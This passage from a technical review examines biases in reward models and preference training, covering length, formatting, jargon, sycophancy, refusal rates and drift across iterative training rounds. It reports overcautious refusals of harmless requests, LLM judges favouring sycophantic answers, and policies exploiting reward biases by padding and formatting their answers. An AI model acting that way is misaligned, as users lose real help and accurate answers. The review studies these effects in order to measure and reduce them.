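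The correction can reverse a result about length. In one example, an internet user's account of moving from the website Digg scored 0.137, a shortened version 0.113, and a version lengthened again 0.110. Comparing the shortened version with the original suggests that extra length adds 0.024 to the score, but comparing it with the relengthened version shows that it subtracts 0.003. Over whole datasets, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with RATE than with a simple comparison of long and short answers. They suggest that the length bias reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

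Rewriting twice cannot remove other changes that always accompany a change in the feature. If the rewriter adds an example whenever it lengthens an answer and removes an example whenever it shortens one, the measured effect of length includes the effect of the example.

### Five features, tested on models and people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to compare models with people on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (touching on many points without saying anything specific about them).

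The experiments used 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, these were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions were generated to express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a poor one. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken it. The two rewrites formed the pair.

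Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were paid online workers in the United Kingdom and the United States who had passed a test for AI tasks. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs. The models were four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, and three language models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

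Two measures summarise the results. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the answer with more of the feature minus the score of the other answer in pair $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the answer with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{skew rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \text{miscalibration rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\big|$$

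The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature. It indicates a bias only if it differs from the same share for people, whose preferences serve here as the intended distribution. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree.

| Feature | Reward models prefer more of it | People prefer more of it | Pairs with a unanimous human verdict |
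|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 57% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 22% |

Averaged over the five features, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Their strongest preference in the table, for structure, is also the one that people share. The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, but still more than twice as often as people did.

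The three language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models preferred it about as often as people did, but not for the same questions, and they disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs.

Some of this disagreement arises because the human judges disagreed with each other. The last column of the table is calculated from the published agreement rates, which count a unanimous verdict as 1 and a majority of two as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous a quarter of the time, and for length and sycophancy the judges were unanimous no more often than that. They could also vote for a tie, which may explain part of the low agreement. Overall, the judges clearly leaned against the longer answers, but they hardly agreed on which ones to reject. A model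 with exactly the average person's taste would still conflict with many of these majorities, so for length the gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is better evidence of a bias than the miscalibration rate.

The result for structure may also be unreliable. For the second structure rewrite, the appendix repeats the sycophancy instruction to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers did use that instruction, both answers in a pair may have been structured, and the 89.5% would not measure a preference for structure.

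### The link to the training data

To find out where the models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the verdicts was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Noise in the human votes would move their correlation towards zero but would not make it negative, so the models and the people seem to respond to these features differently.

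The researchers conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data. The rates for structure, 65.5% in the data and 89.5% in the models, are not evidence of this because they are not comparable. The skew rate counts any positive difference in score as a preference, however small. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% exactly would add $\ln(0.655/0.345)\approx0.64$ to the score of a structured answer, so its skew rate would be 100% if the answers were otherwise equal. How a policy responds to this bonus depends on its size, which the skew rate does not measure.

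The figures for jargon are harder to explain as simple imitation of the training data. Answers with jargon won slightly more than half of the training pairs that differed in jargon, but people chose them in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs. In ordinary data, a judge may choose an answer with jargon for the expert content that comes with it, and a reward model may learn to reward the jargon itself. This explanation is plausible, but different people labelled the training data and judged the rewrites. The training collection also includes OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counteract known biases, so the collection's labels don't simply record what people like.

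### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Using human choices as the standard assumes that people can see what is wrong with an answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how far an assertive tone interferes with this. They did not rewrite finished answers. Instead, they gave five models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously or with authority, then had crowdworkers mark errors in the answers. The researchers checked a subset themselves as an estimate of the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

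| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many probably did not, since they missed most errors even in the answers generated without an instruction about tone.

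Each instruction produced a new answer with different content, so these are not counterfactual pairs. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Comparing the crowdworkers with the researchers partly corrects for this, because both groups assessed the same kind of answers. But this comparison relies on the researchers' labels, and the researchers knew the hypothesis. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are not strictly unbiased.

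In another part of the study, some answers were responses to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgements about particular errors. When a different group gave each answer a single overall score, refusals lowered the score far more than factual errors did. A reward model trained on such scores would learn relatively little about truth, even if it added no bias of its own.

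### Separating length from information

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's preferences with people's without rewriting any answers. GPT-4 first judged one small model's answers to three creative writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large. The researchers note that this does not prove bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

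They therefore turned to the human choices in HH-RLHF and measured verbosity bias as a difference between two error rates:

$$P(\text{model disagrees}\mid\text{person chose shorter})-P(\text{model disagrees}\mid\text{person chose longer})$$

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. Both models agreed with people much less often when people had chosen the shorter answer.

A model can have a positive verbosity bias without favouring length more than people do. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a model also does so in 60% of pairs but otherwise picks at random. The model disagrees with 60% of people's choices for a shorter answer and 40% of their choices for a longer one, so its verbosity bias is 0.2. People did tend to choose the longer answer in this dataset, and their labels are noisy, so some of GPT-4's 0.328 may arise in the same way. Showing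 that GPT-4 favours length more than people do would also require knowing how often each chose the longer answer overall.

Neither of these experiments can distinguish a preference for the words themselves from a preference for what they convey. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They assume that an answer's quality depends on its desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and its information mass, which they measure by entropy. On this view, length matters because longer answers usually contain more information.

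In the main experiments, GPT-4 both wrote and judged answers to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times made it much longer but added no information, and it won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers with long passages of unrelated detail also clearly lost. Answers won 65.8% of the time when GPT-4 was told to be detailed and 16.0% when it was told to be concise. With 25 human judges, who were professionals and researchers in the technology industry, the win rates were similar, at 61.6% and 10.8%.

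This is good evidence that GPT-4 does not reward length as such, but weaker evidence that it rewards information. An instruction to be detailed changes more than the amount of information, and entropy measures the variety in a text, not its usefulness. Repeating a point in new words would probably raise the entropy without helping the reader.

Hu and colleagues then replaced the reference answers with ones of similar length. People's preference for the detailed answers fell from 61.6% to 56.0%, while their preference for the concise ones rose from 10.8% to 29.6%. Matching the length therefore moved both figures about halfway to 50%. Something other than length must explain the remaining gap, but it may lie in the new references rather than the answers being tested, because GPT-4 had to write those references to a word limit and may have written them less well.

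### Longer answers win on Arena and lose when rewritten

On Chatbot Arena, the longer answer wins 58% of the time, and it wins more often in MultiPref and PRISM. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, people chose the longer answer only 33.7% of the time, even though the questions came from Arena.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The figure for length comes from 89 pairs with a clear majority, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Even the top of that range, 44%, is well below 58%.

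The judges also differed, which could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Arena's visitors ask their own questions and may welcome extra material on a subject they care about. The judges of the rewritten pairs were paid to read answers to other people's questions, in a task meant to take three to four minutes, and may have found the extra length tiresome. But MultiPref's annotators also judged answers to prompts they had not written, and they preferred longer answers 68% of the time.

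A better explanation is that the extra text in the longer Arena answers differed from the extra text in the rewrites. On Arena, the two answers come from separate attempts, often by different models, and the longer one may cover something that the shorter one missed. For the rewrites, GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer and "change *nothing* else", which was likely to produce padding. The results of Hu and colleagues fit this explanation, since detailed answers won and repetitive or rambling ones lost. The drop for jargon fits too, since jargon often comes with useful content in ordinary answers and loses much of its appeal without it.

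The rewrites may have added more than filler, though. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. The longer sentence contains more information, but a reader might reject it just for its very clumsy prose. The researchers don't report how much information the rewrites added, so the padding explanation remains a conjecture.

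The starting length could matter too. GPT-4o's first answers, written to be as helpful as possible, may already have been long enough for one-sentence questions. Hosking and colleagues found that people's ratings rise with length only until repetition becomes a problem. Hu and colleagues found a limit in GPT-4's judgements too. Its answers of 600 to 800 words beat the standard references 71.2% of the time, but those of 800 to 1,000 words won only 67.0% of the time. If people's preferences also peak at a certain length, most of the Arena pairs could be below that length and most of the rewritten pairs above it.

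An experiment could test these explanations by giving the same judges three versions of each answer: a short one, a padded one, and one with relevant additions that is as long as the padded one. If people preferred the version with relevant additions to the short one, and the short one to the padded one, the two sets of results would be consistent. Repeating this with longer starting answers would show at what length people stop preferring extra material.

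### When a preference for length is a bias

Saito and colleagues argue that a judge should consider verbosity when comparing two answers, unlike attributes such as race or gender, which should never affect a decision. A preference for longer answers is therefore not wrong in itself, and they count it as a bias only where the model's choices depart from human ones. By that standard, a model that favors long answers exactly as much as people do has no verbosity bias, whatever people's reasons are.

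Agreement with human votes is a convenient standard for replacing human labels with AI feedback, but the results on assertiveness count against it. If people overlook errors in confident answers, a model that copies them will overlook the same errors. People could make a similar mistake about length, for instance by taking a long answer as a sign of care without reading all of it, and a model that agreed with their votes would repeat that mistake.

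Treating every effect of length as a bias can overcorrect. The length-controlled win rate statistically adjusts a model's results for the length of its answers. In the study by Hu and colleagues, people preferred the concise answers only 10.8% of the time, but the adjustment raised their win rate to 35.2%, rewarding brevity that most readers did not want. The adjustment may still be useful for comparing models whose developers have an incentive to pad answers, but the adjusted rate no longer estimates what people prefer.

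Whether a longer answer deserves a higher score seems to depend on what the extra words do for the reader. A warning about kidney disease makes an answer about ibuprofen better, so a reward model should score it higher, but a second paragraph that repeats the dose should not raise the score. On this view, the 60.1% in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* indicates a bias to the extent that the rewrites were padding, while the 58% on Arena could reflect a sensible preference for fuller answers.

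Even a sensible preference can lead to a bias, because a reward model trained on pairs like those on Arena may learn to reward length itself, even when the extra text is padding.

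## Training experiments: length, formatting and refusal after one round

A reward model may prefer longer answers without making the policy write noticeably longer ones, and a policy may start writing more for reasons unrelated to the labels. To link the reward model's preference to the length of the policy's answers, researchers have to train a policy and compare its answers with those it gave before training. The most informative experiments also deliberately change the preference data while keeping the model, prompts and settings the same. Most of the work on length instead used existing datasets unchanged and recorded the results.

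### Length under reinforcement learning

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of length from the preference labels to the trained policy on three helpfulness datasets. WebGPT has human labels for long answers to open questions. Stack has technical questions and uses upvotes as labels. RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions to be unhelpful. The researchers took 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already learned from example answers and trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF.

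| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward, for answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

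To calculate the last row, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bucket:

$$\text{non-length gain}=\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of all answers in bucket $b$. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82, but only by 0.02 among answers of similar length. By this measure, length accounts for about 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The paper's text gives a range of 70–90% for WebGPT and RLCD, which is closer to the 85% and 81% from its runs with a stronger KL penalty.

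The 98% figure is less reliable than it looks, because after ordinary PPO on WebGPT, few answers fell in the same length buckets as before. The runs with the stronger penalty have more overlap and probably give a better estimate. The calculation also counts any improvement in content that comes with longer answers as an effect of length.

The WebGPT dataset had the smallest length imbalance in its labels, yet it produced the reward model whose scores correlated most strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how far each reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one during training. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs with a large positive gap and the shorter one in pairs with a large negative gap, where the model was confidently wrong. A modest length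 imbalance can therefore have a large effect if the other reasons for a choice are too hard for the model to learn.

### Rewarding length alone, and removing the imbalance

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that uses only the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Policies trained on this reward won 56% of comparisons against the starting model on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

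The judges were language models standing in for people, and although they may favour long answers themselves, that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, whereas answers from the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so that the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing more. Without the penalty, the WebGPT answers were longer but the win rate fell to 53%.

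Neither experiment shows that the imbalance in the labels caused the growth. To test this, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every length difference, then trained new reward models.

On Stack, the correlation between length and reward dropped from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers shrank from 203 tokens before training to 148 after, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO answers 57% of the time. This is good evidence that the imbalance had made answers longer there, although balancing also left the reward model with less data.

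On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation (0.67 to 0.62), and the answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens. Balancing removes length as a direct clue to the label, but a reward model may still score answers higher for something that goes with length in the policy's own answers, such as detail. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

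### A correlation does not predict how much longer answers become

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, measured the correlation between length and reward, and the change in answer length after PPO, for three models of about 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. The correlation was 0.39 for BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Answers grew most for the model with the weakest correlation. After PPO, Alpaca's were 34% longer, LLaMA's 7% and BLOOMZ's 2%.

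Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but there are two reasons not to expect a close match. A correlation shows how consistently reward rises with length, not how much reward an extra sentence earns. Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation on the dataset's evaluation examples, while PPO uses the reward model to score the policy's own outputs, which change during training.

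The KL penalty also affects length. When Shen and colleagues removed it in training a model to summarise Reddit posts, the average summary was more than four times as long as with a coefficient of 0.05, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average WebGPT answer fell from 230 tokens to 120. The same change had little effect on Stack (257 to 250) and almost none on RLCD (94 to 97). The RLCD result does not fit the calculations for a single yes-or-no feature, which predict less growth under a larger penalty.

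In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the growth comes from random errors, which developers could average out. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random seeds for their initial training and for their later training on preferences. The models were about equally accurate on held-out data from the original distribution. But when two models with different initial training seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

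Combining five reward models into an ensemble reduced the damage from such disagreements but did not help where all five made the same mistake. In one example, all five gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not respond to the user. The models differ in their random seeds but share any skew in the labels, so averaging them preserves that skew.

Whether outputs became longer or shorter also depended on the training signal. Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation models became too verbose when trained for human judgements of quality, and too brief when rewarded for agreeing with the source document. A short summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The two experiments used different source texts, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes answers longer whatever the reward.

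### Length growth under DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO can also amplify length bias, even though it trains directly on the preference pairs and never uses a reward model to score new answers. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF and on human judgements of Reddit summaries. The chosen answers were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in HH-RLHF (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and 8% longer in the summaries (37.9 against 35.2). The trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

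On HH-RLHF with $\beta=0.1$, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, and further training only increased length and KL divergence.

To see what the policy had learned, Park and colleagues used the score that DPO implies for any answer, $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. This implied reward had little or no relation to length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the policy had written. A developer who tested for length bias only on the dataset would have missed most of it. This may also be why correlations on HH-RLHF were so uninformative about growth in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

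Their remedy subtracts a cost of $\alpha$ for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective, so that the policy maximises $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ minus the usual KL penalty. Solving for the reward as in ordinary DPO gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels as before, but the lengths of the two answers differ and stay in the loss. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ as the scores that DPO implies for the chosen and the rejected answer, the loss is

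$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w-s_l+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|)\big]$$

The added terms attribute part of each preference to length. If $\alpha=0.01$ and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the expression in brackets equals 1 before training, because the first two terms are zero. The probability of the choice in the loss is then already 73%, so the pair's gradient has a weight of 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Ordinary DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5 at this stage.

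With the length term, average answer lengths stayed much closer to the starting model's. Regularised policies with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO policies with $\beta=0.5$, but had higher win rates, by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on the summaries, and a larger KL divergence from the reference model. The length term targets only length, while a large $\beta$ keeps answers short by limiting every kind of change from the reference model.

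Park and colleagues tested only one small model and two datasets. Their method also requires the developer to choose $\alpha$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the right value is the reward that judges give to an extra token regardless of what it adds to the answer. The developer cannot work out that value from the labels alone, because longer answers may also be better. Too large an $\alpha$ would teach the policy to leave out things that people wanted.

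### Formatting: what a few hundred pairs can do

An experiment on formatting gives the clearest test of the data's effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built a baseline dataset from UltraFeedback by removing every pair in which either answer had bold type or lists. They then added small numbers of new pairs in which the two answers differed only in this formatting, and the label always favoured the formatted one. The reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, was otherwise the same throughout.

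The researchers tested each reward model on 200 more pairs of this kind. A model with no preference should choose the formatted answer half the time.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points, so the baseline's 57.5% for bold is barely distinguishable from no preference. The rise for bold at 0.14% is within that margin, but at 0.70% the preference for bold is 30.5 points above the baseline and the preference for lists is 26.5 points above it. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before any filtering for format, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs.

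The experiment shows that a reward model needs very few examples to learn a preference when the rest of the data contain no evidence about it. The baseline had no pairs with the formatting, so the added pairs were the only evidence, and all of them favored the formatted answer. The result therefore doesn't show that 1% of bad labels can outweigh the other 99%. In an ordinary dataset, formatted answers also lose many comparisons, and a few hundred one-sided pairs would probably have less effect. The test pairs also came from the same process as the added ones, which makes the learned preference easy to detect.

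Zhang and colleagues next used these reward models for best-of-N selection among answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The reward model trained on data with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs raised the share of answers with bold from 42.8% for a single draw to 51.9% for the best of 256, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The increase in bold is modest for a reward model that picks the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 83% of the time. Its bonus for bold may be small compared with the score differences due to content among 256 answers, or many prompts may have produced answers that all contained bold or all lacked it.

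For DPO, the researchers had the same Llama model write five answers to each prompt, then trained it on the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest. Both kinds of formatting increased with all four reward models, including the baseline. Reward models trained on biased pairs generally further increased the kind of formatting those pairs favored. Zhang and colleagues interpret the increase under the baseline as a sign that removing formatted pairs is not enough. Another possible explanation is that the baseline reward model had learned to reward detail, and answers with lists tend to be more detailed.

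A second set of runs began from a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned only from example answers and hardly ever used bold. Here the reward model had seen both kinds of biased pairs:

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

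Offline DPO here means that the starting model wrote all the answers in advance. Under this method, lists gained far more than bold in percentage points, but the odds of bold rose about twelvefold while the odds of lists rose about twofold. Odds are the natural scale for the effect of a reward bonus, so the feature that training favored most strongly can still be rare afterward.

PPO scores new answers as the policy changes, which gives it more chances to find features that raise the reward. Splitting the same prompts over three rounds of DPO had a similar effect and brought bold to 26.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such online methods exploit the bias more efficiently. Their PPO run also began with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, so part of its larger increase may come from the weaker penalty.

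Win rates roughly doubled or tripled while the formatting spread, so a developer watching only the benchmark would have seen steady progress. Some of that progress may well be real, but the win rate is adjusted for length and not for bold type. In the same paper, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of an answer in 80% of matched pairs and the plain version in 1%, with ties in the rest.

### Which internal features the training used

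In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal features, which can reveal learned changes that counts of words and bullet points miss. They left the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 unchanged and trained a small add-on that could only turn these features up or down. A sparse autoencoder had already extracted the features, and each had an automatically generated description, such as "dashes in text".

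The add-on was trained on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length and uses no reference model. A language model sorted the features into style (markdown, lists, punctuation), alignment (ethics, safety, honesty) and everything else. Training raised style features' share of active features by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and lowered alignment features' share by 44% and 54%.

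The fall in alignment features' share is partly arithmetic, because a larger share for style leaves less for everything else. Based on the published shares, the combined share of non-style features fell by about 37% in the smaller model and 34% in the larger one. Alignment features in the smaller model therefore declined only a little more than non-style features overall.

A stronger test switched off the add-on's changes to one category and measured how much of its improvement on the preference data disappeared. Based on calculations from the published losses, switching off the style changes removed 58% of the improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. Switching off the alignment changes removed 1% and 6%, respectively. The add-on relied more on style than on alignment in both models, but the larger one kept most of the improvement without the style changes.

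Ferrao and colleagues also trained new add-ons that could not change the style features. The larger model still reached nearly the same loss on the preference data (2.62 instead of 2.46), so changing style was an easy way to match the labels but not the only one. The smaller model's loss was much higher (3.90 instead of 2.58). Both models scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but the larger model gained less than one point.

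These results may not carry over to ordinary preference training, because the add-on ruined the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and it no longer solved any of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A model whose output had to stay readable might use style much less. The feature labels are also approximate, since the language model's agreement with manual sorting ranged from moderate to good.

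The average answer became 30% shorter in the smaller model and 16% longer in the larger one. Incoherent output and SimPO's division by length are possible reasons. Park and colleagues saw answer length double, but training on preference pairs does not always have that effect.

### Which experiments test the labels

The studies differ in what the researchers changed, and therefore in what they can say about the data:

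| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Tests whether the labels cause the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, ordinary PPO | Nothing in the data | No, it records length before and after |
| Singhal and colleagues, balanced data | The balance of lengths, and with it the amount of data | Partly |
| Shen and colleagues, summaries | The KL penalty | No |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | The random seeds of the reward models | No, it separates chance errors from shared ones |
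| Park and colleagues | $\beta$ and the cost per token | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, added pairs | The number of pairs favouring a format | Yes for the reward model, less directly for the policy |
| Ferrao and colleagues | The internal features open to training | No |

Changing the penalty or how much each token is penalized can still reveal a great deal about how a skew grows, but not whether it came from the labels, the model's earlier training or the algorithm.

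### Refusals and the share of harmlessness data

Too much weight on harmlessness can have a similar effect on refusals. Bai and colleagues reported that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy when they expressed mild displeasure. They put this down to optimising harmlessness too far and helpfulness too little. A model can earn a good harmlessness score just by recognising a risky request and declining it, without the knowledge that a helpful answer requires.

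Many things changed at once in this project, so the observation does not show how many refusals a given share of harmlessness data produces. The nearest comparison on the same data is by Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose reward model trained only on harmlessness did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. But they scored existing answers rather than training policies, so their figures can't show how often a policy would refuse a harmless request.

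A simple calculation suggests that the share of harmlessness data could matter a lot. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish harmful requests from similar-sounding harmless ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and that refusals win 90% of the relevant pairs in the harmlessness data and 20% in the helpfulness data. Refusals then win 48% overall if 40% of these pairs come from the harmlessness data, and 55% if half do. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that refuses half of such requests, the formula for a single feature gives a refusal rate of 31% in the first case and 88% in the second.

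Real reward models can distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, and the better they do this, the smaller the jump in refusals. A direct test would keep the total number of preference pairs constant, vary only the share about harmlessness, and count refusals separately for the two kinds of request. Counting only refusals of harmful requests would make every additional refusal look like an improvement.

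Such a test would also have to account for formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that in the safety part of RewardBench, an earlier version of the reward model test mentioned above, only the rejected answer had a list in 8.4% of pairs, and only the chosen answer had one in 3.7%. This is probably because harmful instructions are often written as numbered steps, while a refusal is a sentence or two. A reward model that has learned to favour lists would lean towards the harmful answer in some of these pairs, and training a policy with it could reduce refusals even if no label had rewarded compliance.

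## Training experiments: drift over repeated rounds

As a policy changes during training, a fixed set of preference pairs becomes less informative about the answers the policy now writes. In online preference learning, the current policy therefore writes new answers for labelling in each round. This usually produces a better model than training once, but any skew in the new labels is applied to answers that earlier labels have already shaped.

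### The feedback loop

In each round, the policy writes two or more answers to every new prompt, and a reward signal picks the better one. Training on these pairs produces the next policy, which writes the answers for the following round. If the reward signal favours headings, the policy already uses them more often when the second round begins.

Automatic labels can be more one-sided than human ones. Human judges with a preference for headings may choose them in only 60% of otherwise equal pairs, whereas a labeller that always picks the higher-scoring answer will choose them in every such pair if headings raise the score even slightly. The earlier calculation, in which headings spread from 50% to 84% of answers over four rounds, assumed a constant 60% preference, so it may understate the drift.

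The spread of a yes-or-no feature also slows as the feature becomes common, because fewer pairs of answers differ in it. If a share $p$ of answers has headings, the probability that only one of two independent answers has them is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% at $p=50\%$, 27% at 84% and 4% at 98%. A pair in which both answers have headings doesn't train the model to add more. In five rounds of RLHF in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), a feature spread rapidly at first and much less later, once both answers in most new pairs had it. This limit doesn't apply to length, because one of two answers is nearly always longer.

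The experiments below use two versions of the loop. Iterative DPO labels new answers with a separate reward model. SPA (Spread Preference Annotation) labels them with the score that DPO implies, which is computed from the policy itself. It marks as chosen the answer whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model. Suppose earlier training doubled the probability of a long answer and left that of a short one unchanged. At $\beta=0.1$, the implied preference for the long answer is only 52%, but SPA still labels it as chosen. The next round then trains on that label as if it were certain.

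### Length and formatting from round to round

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) measured how much this kind of self-labelling favours length. In the first set of pairs that the policy wrote and labelled, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Subtracting a suitable length penalty from the implied score changed the average difference to −21 characters. Without such a penalty, the next round of training reinforces the long answers and the policy writes even longer ones.

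A separate reward model does not prevent answers from growing longer. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of Iterative DPO without a length penalty produced answers almost three times as long as GPT-4's. The policy's win rate also rose quickly, but its length-adjusted win rate was 12%, far below the unadjusted figure.

The formatting experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how much the extra rounds contribute. They used the same reward model throughout, and it favoured bold type and lists. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much formatting as a policy trained offline on all 60,000, so tripling the data within one round added little. Two further rounds of 20,000 prompts each added a lot more formatting.

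The researchers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy after each round. This has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$ and may have caused some of the extra formatting. Repeating the three rounds with the original reference model would show how much came from the new answers.

### How PFP assigns features to new prompts

Kim and colleagues designed preference feature preservation (PFP) to stop the loop from drifting. The method sets in advance which features each new answer should have, and aims to keep the overall mix the same as in the original labels.

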